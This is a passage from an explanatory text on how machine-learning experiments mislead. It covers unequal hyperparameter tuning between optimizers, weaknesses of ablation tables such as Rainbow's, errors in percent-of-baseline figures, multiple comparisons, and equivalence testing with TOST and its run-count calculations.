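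In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) give a similar curve for optimizers. They tried 23 settings each of AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image models. Using the average loss over training, they then calculated how much worse the best of k randomly chosen settings would be than the best of all 23.

| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
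| AdamW | 7.52% | 0.42% | 0.09% |
| Muon | 13.66% | 1.69% | 0.67% |

At the settings Akhtar and colleagues selected, Muon's loss was 3 to 4% lower than AdamW's on the language models and 17 to 22% lower on the image models. Using one random setting instead raises Muon's loss by about 6 percentage points more than AdamW's, on average over the four tasks. If that average also holds for the language models, a user who tries one setting would do better on them with AdamW, while a user who tries five would do better with Muon. The researchers compared the 23 settings with only one seed, so some of the differences between settings may be noise.

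### How AlgoPerf counts tuning

AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, has rules for tuning. It measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a target result on fixed hardware. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), the results paper from October, describes the benchmark's two tracks, either of which teams can enter. In the external-tuning track, a team submits a range or list of settings, which must be the same for every task. In the self-tuning track, the team submits one fixed configuration for all nine tasks and gets 1.5 times as much running time. This track rewards optimizers that don't need careful tuning, since repeated trials are often too expensive in large training jobs.

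An algorithm's score depends on how many tasks it completes within various multiples of the fastest entrant's time. A score of 1 means it was fastest on every task. The first competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. A version of Shampoo won the external-tuning track, and Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track with 0.85. In the self-tuning track, the baseline, an existing method, scored 0.82, and the next-best submission scored only 0.33.

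MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* makes all submissions and training logs public, so others can check how each algorithm ran. But the time limits apply only to the scored runs, so a team with more computing power can try more configurations before submitting one.

### The case against equal budgets

Giving every method the same number of trials can still leave them unequally tuned, because methods differ in how many hyperparameters matter. Wen and colleagues found that when model size or the amount of text changed, Muon needed a new learning rate, while AdamW could also need a new weight decay, batch size and warm-up length. Trying five values of each would mean 5 settings for Muon and 625 for AdamW, so twenty trials would cover all of Muon's settings but only about 3% of AdamW's. These counts are uncertain, because Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's weight decay also has to change with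 model size.

The range searched can matter more than the number of trials. A thousand trials of AdamW with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001 would all miss 0.008. Akhtar and colleagues point out that trying the same number of settings for each optimizer does not guarantee equal coverage of the possibilities or equal tuning time. The Muon program they used took two to three times as long as AdamW to train on the same amount of data, so equal numbers of trials gave Muon far more computing time.

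AdamW's default settings come from years of other people's experiments, which no paper counts as part of its tuning budget. Someone choosing an optimizer today benefits from those experiments, so it is reasonable to let AdamW start from good defaults. But the resulting comparison is weak evidence of which optimizer would be better once people had as much experience with both. The inventors of a new optimizer may also have tried hundreds of settings before the experiments they report, and counting only the final search would make their method look easier to tune than it is.

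Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer until further changes to single hyperparameters stopped helping, rather than giving each the same number of trials. That suits a laboratory that can run a thorough search before a large training run. For a user who can run only five trials, a curve of expected best scores is more useful, provided the authors state the range of settings and how they chose it.

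## Ablation tables and claims of no difference

Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons between versions of a single method. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, train the rest and compare its score with the full system's. They have usually tuned the full system, but often not the reduced versions. Many papers report the results in a table with one row per removed part, giving each score as a percentage of the full system's. A row such as "without X: 97%" may lead readers to conclude that X contributes 3%, that the method hardly needs X, or even that the method is robust.

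### The Rainbow ablation

A well-known example is Rainbow, the Atari agent that DER and the other algorithms in the Atari 100k study build on. Rainbow extends DQN, whose network predicts the total future reward of each possible action. DQN stores its last million steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) added six published improvements to DQN, then removed each in turn from the finished agent. They measured performance by the median normalized score over 57 games, on a scale where a human expert scores 100%. The full agent reached 223%, compared with 79% for DQN.

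| Part | What it does | Effect of removing it on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay | trains more often on stored steps where the prediction was most wrong | large drop |
| Multi-step learning | adds up three actual rewards, not one, before relying on a prediction | large drop |
| Distributional learning | predicts the distribution of possible returns instead of their average | none for 40 million frames, then a drop |
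| Noisy networks | explores by adding noise to the network's weights | drop |
| Dueling networks | estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action | no "significant difference" |
| Double Q-learning | chooses the next action with one copy of the network and evaluates it with another, to avoid overestimates | small |

The main text doesn't state how many runs each agent had per game, gives the medians without error bars and describes no statistical test to support the word "significant". More runs would have taken a lot of processor time. One run took about ten days, so running each of the seven agents once on all 57 games took roughly 4,000 days of processor time. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimate that producing the evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 processor-hours. Their figure assumes five runs of five days on each game for the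 full agent and excludes the ablations.

The evidence for the two largest effects is still strong. The full agent beat both the version without prioritized replay and the version without multi-step learning in 53 of the 57 games, which would almost never happen by chance, even with one run per game. The evidence on dueling networks and double Q-learning is much weaker. On the smaller Atari 100k suite, it took 25 runs per game to reliably detect a 25% rise in the median, so a small change in Rainbow's median could easily be noise, and a real effect could easily be missed.

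The median can also miss large effects. With 57 games, it is the 29th-highest score, so a part that doubled every score above it would leave it unchanged. Hessel and colleagues found that dueling networks perhaps helped in games where the agent already played better than humans and hurt in games where it played badly. They nevertheless conclude that all but one of the six parts clearly helped, which is hard to reconcile with their description of double Q-learning as sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful.

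Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the experiment on tasks that train much faster. They added each part to DQN and removed each from Rainbow, with ten runs on each of five miniature Atari games and 100 runs on four classic control tasks, where ten had been inconclusive. They also found that combining all the parts gives the best agent overall. But removing distributional learning sometimes raised the score, as on Mountain Car and the miniature Seaquest, and adding it to DQN sometimes lowered it. The ranking of the parts therefore depends partly on the tasks.

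### The error in a percent-of-baseline row

Suppose the full system scores 80 and the version without X scores 76, each averaged over ten runs with a standard error of 1.0. The row in the table is 76/80 = 95%. Both numbers are uncertain, and for a ratio the relative errors combine through their squares:

SE(ratio) ≈ ratio × √( (SE₁/mean₁)² + (SE₂/mean₂)² )

The standard error of the ratio here is 0.95 × √( (1/76)² + (1/80)² ) = 0.017. With the t multiplier of 2.10 for 18 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 99%. X probably contributes something, but its contribution could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Krishnamachari recommends a bootstrap for ratios. Here that means repeatedly resampling the ten runs of each version and dividing the two new averages.

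Some tables set the full system to exactly 100% and give error bars only for the other rows. In this example, that would shrink the standard error from 1.7 to 1.25 percentage points, because it treats the full system's measured score of 80 as exact. Every other row is also divided by that score, so an error in it shifts them all. Suppose no part of the system matters, so that every version has a true score of 80, but the full system's ten runs happen to average 82. The other rows will then scatter around 80/82 = 97.6%, and every part will seem to contribute a little. An error at least this large, in either direction, occurs about one time in twenty.

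Each ablation is compared with the full system, so extra runs of the full system make every comparison more precise. For k ablations and a fixed total number of runs, it is best to run the full system about √k times as often as each ablation. With nine ablations and 96 runs, that means 24 runs of the full system and eight of each ablation. The standard error of each difference is then about 10% lower than with an equal division.

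### Chance findings among many rows

If none of the removed parts matters and a researcher tests each row at the 5% level, a table with six rows has a 26% chance of containing at least one false finding, and a table with ten rows has a 40% chance. These figures assume independent tests. If all ten rows share one baseline, the chance falls to about 29%, but the average stays at half a false finding per table. The false findings occur together in fewer tables because one unlucky baseline affects every row. Breaking the results down by task adds many more comparisons. For example, six ablations on 57 games make 342 comparisons, and about 17 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

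*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends the Holm–Bonferroni method for limiting the chance of even one false finding. The researcher sorts the k p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The drop from 80 to 76 has a p-value of 0.011, which is significant on its own. If it is the smallest of six p-values, however, it is not significant, because the threshold is then 0.05/6, or about 0.0083.

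With few seeds, the corrected significance threshold can be impossible to reach. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) reanalysed an ablation that tested a change to the reward for agents that assign electric cars to charging stations. Six traffic scenarios and four outcome measures gave 24 comparisons, each with seven pairs of runs. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. No effect was significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

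No comparison could have passed with only seven pairs. Even if all seven favour the same version, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁷ = 0.016, while the first threshold is 0.05/24 = 0.002. At least ten pairs are needed for any result to pass. Moumni and colleagues rightly treat the outcome as insufficient evidence of an effect, not as evidence that there is none.

### How percentages mislead

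If a change raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, the error rate falls from 10% to 9%, so an author can describe the same result as a 1% gain in accuracy or a 10% reduction in errors. The choice of zero point matters in a similar way for normalized game scores. If random play earns 100 points and an ablation lowers an agent's score from 400 to 300, the agent keeps 75% of its raw score but only 67% of its lead over random play.

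The percentage reported for a component also depends on which score is the baseline. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six further improvements to Rainbow and reported that the one with the largest effect, a bigger image-processing network called Impala, raised the score by 142%. The same gap is a 59% loss when measured from the full agent's score.

Small baselines inflate ratios. Four agents averaged 1.4% of human level on Seaquest. Doubling that would give 200% of the baseline but only 2.8% of human level. If a baseline scores 2 with a standard error of 1 and another version scores 3, the ratio is 150%. But the baseline's true score could be zero, so the data put no upper limit on the ratio. Hessel and colleagues had a related problem when they plotted performance losses in each game as a percentage of Rainbow's lead over DQN. They left out two games in which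 DQN did better than Rainbow, where the percentage would have had the wrong sign.

Averaging percentages over tasks can make each of two methods look better than the other:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score of B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A in percent of B | 200% | 50% | 125% |
| B in percent of A | 50% | 200% | 125% |

A doubling adds 100 percentage points and a halving takes away only 50, so the arithmetic mean of the ratios favours whichever method is in the numerator. The geometric mean, here √(2 × 0.5) = 1, gives a doubling and a halving equal weight, but it doesn't work with zero or negative scores.

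The median also depends on the reference player. Rainbow's 223% is relative to a human expert. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compares the same published scores with human world records and gets a median of 4.2%, with Rainbow ahead of the record in only two games. The paper also reports that the median fell to 2.6% when Rainbow was retrained and tested under stricter rules, such as sometimes repeating the agent's previous action at random. That fall of 1.6 points is almost as large as the 1.8-point difference between DQN and Rainbow under the stricter rules, so the evaluation protocol mattered nearly as much as all six of Rainbow's parts together.

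### What removing one part leaves out

A reader should first check that the ablation really removed the part. Moumni and colleagues found that a limit on the reward, which was part of their change to the system, was also active in the version meant to lack the change, so their ablation had compared the whole change with a piece of it.

Even when a component is removed cleanly, the ablated system usually runs at settings chosen for the full system. Hessel and colleagues used one learning rate, selected from three candidates, for all variants of Rainbow, and describe no separate tuning of the ablated agents. Suppose a full system scores 80, and without X it scores 77.6 at the same learning rate but 79.6 at its own best rate. The ablation table then shows a 3% loss from removing X, although the loss is only 0.5% after retuning. The 3% figure is right for someone who wants to delete X from a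 running system and change nothing else, but it overstates the loss for someone deciding whether a new system needs X.

Removing one part at a time also does not show how parts interact. The table gives invented scores for two systems with parts X and Y.

| Parts present | X and Y do the same job | X and Y need each other |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 80 | 80 |
| X only | 79 | 60 |
| Y only | 79 | 60 |
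| Neither | 60 | 60 |

An ablation table for the first system shows 99% without X and 99% without Y. A reader may conclude that both are dispensable, but removing both costs 20 points. In the second system each removal costs 20 points, and the two losses add up to 40, although X and Y together are worth only 20. The fourth row is necessary to tell how the parts combine:

interaction = score with both − score with X only − score with Y only + score with neither

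The interaction is −18 for the first system and +20 for the second. Williams mentions that the statistical model for comparing methods can include such interaction terms. An interaction involves four averages instead of two, so measuring it as precisely as a single difference takes four times as many runs in total. Testing every combination of Rainbow's six parts would take 64 agents instead of seven.

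Double Q-learning may be a real case of the first kind. It counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards. Rainbow's distributional part can only represent returns between −10 and 10, and actual returns were often above 10, so the agent underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suspect that this limit already offset the overestimation, leaving little for double Q-learning to correct. They warn that double Q-learning may become more important if the range is widened. Clark and colleagues' agent doesn't need double Q-learning, because another new part stops the agent from relying on the single highest prediction.

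Obando-Ceron and Castro found that changing the optimizer can reverse the effect of a loss function. DQN originally used the Huber loss, which measures prediction errors in a way that limits the influence of very large ones. With the original optimizer, RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to work better than the ordinary squared error, but with the newer optimizer Adam, the squared error did much better. An ablation would therefore have shown that the Huber loss helped or hurt, depending on the optimizer.

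Parts also interact with hyperparameters. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) increased the replay memory from one million to ten million steps, which improved a simplified Rainbow by 28.7% and DQN by 0.1%. They then added parts to DQN and removed parts from Rainbow, one at a time. Multi-step learning was the only addition that let DQN benefit from the larger memory, and the only removal that stopped Rainbow from benefiting. If Rainbow without multi-step learning scored 80% as much as the full agent with the usual memory, it would score only about 62% as much (80/1.287) with ten times the memory, and the ablation table would make multi-step learning look much more important.

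So "97% without X" measures the effect of removing X, not robustness to hyperparameters. Removing either prioritized replay or multi-step learning from Rainbow caused a large drop in performance, but multi-step learning has to be set more carefully. In prioritized replay, an exponent ω controls how strongly the agent favours steps with large errors, and ω = 0 would mean uniform sampling, which amounts to removing the part. Although removal caused one of the largest drops, Hessel and colleagues found that performance hardly changed when they tried values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. In multi-step learning, n is the number of rewards added up, and n = 1 removes the part. Performance was sensitive to n, with 3 better than 5 by the end of training.

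*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) removes three of Rainbow's parts from an agent for simulated robots and calls learning "generally robust to removal of individual components". This is a reasonable description of the final scores in that experiment, though two of the parts helped on the hardest task. The ablation doesn't show that the agent tolerates a badly chosen learning rate. Calculating the sensitivity metrics from the PPO study requires scores at several settings, and an ablation table provides scores at only one.

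### Testing a claim of no difference

When a row in an ablation table is near 100%, papers often claim that the removed part makes no difference. They make the same kind of claim when they say that a method that uses fewer resources performs "on par" with a baseline. A non-significant test cannot support either claim. Colas and colleagues calculated how many runs are needed to detect a difference, but showing that a difference is negligible requires another test.

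Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, adapt a procedure that drug regulators use for generic medicines. A manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs the generic to nearly the same extent as the original, within limits fixed in advance. Unlike in the usual test, the starting hypothesis is that there is a relevant difference, and the data have to rule it out.

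Their example compares two ways of training an image model that should also recognize when a picture is of an unfamiliar kind. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each method had two runs. The standard one scored 0.6998 and 0.7047, and the alternative 0.7003 and 0.7155. The test goes as follows:

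1. Choose the equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as none in practice. Here it is 0.01.
2. Calculate the difference between the means, 0.0056, and its standard error, 0.0080.
3. Test whether the difference is above −0.01, and separately whether it is below +0.01, each at the 5% level.
4. Declare the methods equivalent only if both tests succeed.

The procedure is called TOST, for two one-sided tests. It gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test uses a 5% significance level. Here the interval runs from −0.032 to 0.043, and the larger of the two p-values is 0.33. The four runs are compatible with equivalence and also with a relevant advantage for either method.

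This outcome was almost certain beforehand. With two runs per method and the observed spread, a typical 90% interval extends 0.023 to each side, so it would not fit within ±0.01 even if the measured difference were zero. The test can succeed in showing equivalence only if the runs are unusually similar. In simulations with the same spread, it succeeded about 3% of the time.

For a true difference of zero, a run-to-run standard deviation s and a margin δ, the number of runs per method for 80% power is approximately

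n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (s/δ)² ≈ 17.1 × (s/δ)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side, or 20% in total. With s = 0.0080, this gives 11 runs, and a small-sample correction raises that to 12.

| Margin | Runs per method for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45 | 56 |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.015 | 6 | 8 |
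| 0.02 | 5 | 5 |

Knopov and Shvai don't trust the formula below five runs, so they raise smaller results to five. All these numbers assume that the methods are exactly equal, which is the case that needs the fewest runs. If the true difference is the observed 0.0056, twelve runs give only 36% power at a margin of 0.01, and 80% power takes about 42 runs. The estimate of 12 is also rough because it relies on a spread calculated from two runs per method. If the scores are normally distributed, the data are consistent with a requirement of anywhere from 4 to about 430 runs.

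A pilot helps, but the test that follows can still have less power than planned. Knopov and Shvai simulated the whole procedure with a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. They took a pilot of five runs per method, put its standard deviation into the formula and drew fresh runs for the test. The power was 60 to 66% instead of the planned 80%, because most pilots underestimated the spread. Using an upper confidence limit for the pilot's variance raised the power to 78 to 80%, but took about one and a half times as much compute.

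The same calculation applies to the 97% row. With scores of 80 and 77.6 and standard errors of 1.0, an ordinary t-test gives p = 0.11, which a paper might report as "no significant effect". The 90% interval for the effect of removing X runs from −4.9 to about 0, which is enough to show that the effect is smaller than 5 points but not that it is smaller than 2. Showing that it is smaller than 2 points would take about 44 runs of each version, even if X contributed nothing.

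Claiming that none of six parts matters is even harder. Each row has to pass its own test, and because a single failure defeats the claim, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. But if the tests are independent and each has 80% power, all six succeed only 26% of the time. Averaging over tasks avoids the separate tests, but a small average difference doesn't show that the difference is small on every task. In the AUROC example, the two methods' averages over five sets of unfamiliar pictures differed by 0.0056, but the alternative method was 0.028 better on one set and 0.012 worse on another.

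Rare failures can make the test too lenient. If one version fails completely in 5% of its runs, five runs will usually contain no failure, and the two versions may pass the test even though their true averages differ by more than the margin. Knopov and Shvai therefore advise checking the individual runs for failures before testing the mean.

### Who sets the margin

A regulator sets the limits for generic drugs, but machine-learning authors usually choose their own margin, and they benefit from a wide one. Widening the margin from 0.01 to 0.02 in the example cuts the required runs from 12 to 5. An author who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can almost always make it wide enough to claim no difference.

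Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. The alternative training method in their example is more complicated to implement and tune, so they judged that a gain below 0.01 would not justify the extra work. They reject basing the margin on the smallest difference that the available runs could detect, because that reflects the budget rather than what matters to a user. They acknowledge that their own example is not ideal, because the original study chose its margin only at the analysis stage.

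People who use a method are often better placed than its inventors to choose the margin, because they know which differences matter in their application. Authors can let readers apply their own margins by publishing the 90% interval. Stating a margin in the units of the score is also safer than stating it as a percentage of the baseline. For a baseline with 95% accuracy, "within 5% of the baseline" permits a fall to 90.25%, which almost doubles the number of errors.

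The margin can also be one-sided. Someone who wants to drop X to simplify a system only needs to know that the score doesn't fall by more than the margin. One of the two tests is then enough, and the factor of 17.1 in the formula falls to 12.4, so the test takes about a quarter fewer runs.

### Equivalence between two hyperparameter settings

The test works just as well for two settings of one method as for two methods. Knopov and Shvai applied it to the published results of the 25 MultiBERTs models, each fine-tuned at two learning rates, 0.00002 and 0.00005, on the sentence-pair tasks MNLI and RTE and the film-review task SST-2. The differences are in percentage points of accuracy, and positive values mean the lower rate was more accurate.

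| Task | Difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | yes | yes |
| SST-2 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | not shown | yes |
| RTE | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | no | no |

On MNLI the difference is clearly above zero but too small to matter at either margin, so the data support a claim that results are robust to the choice between these two learning rates. On SST-2 the interval exceeds the one-point margin by 0.01. On RTE the same change lowers the score by almost ten points. Results on RTE also vary far more with the seed, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points in one configuration, compared with 0.2 on MNLI. Given the combined spread at the two learning rates, showing that the difference on RTE is within one point would take 397 runs per setting even if the two rates were equally good.
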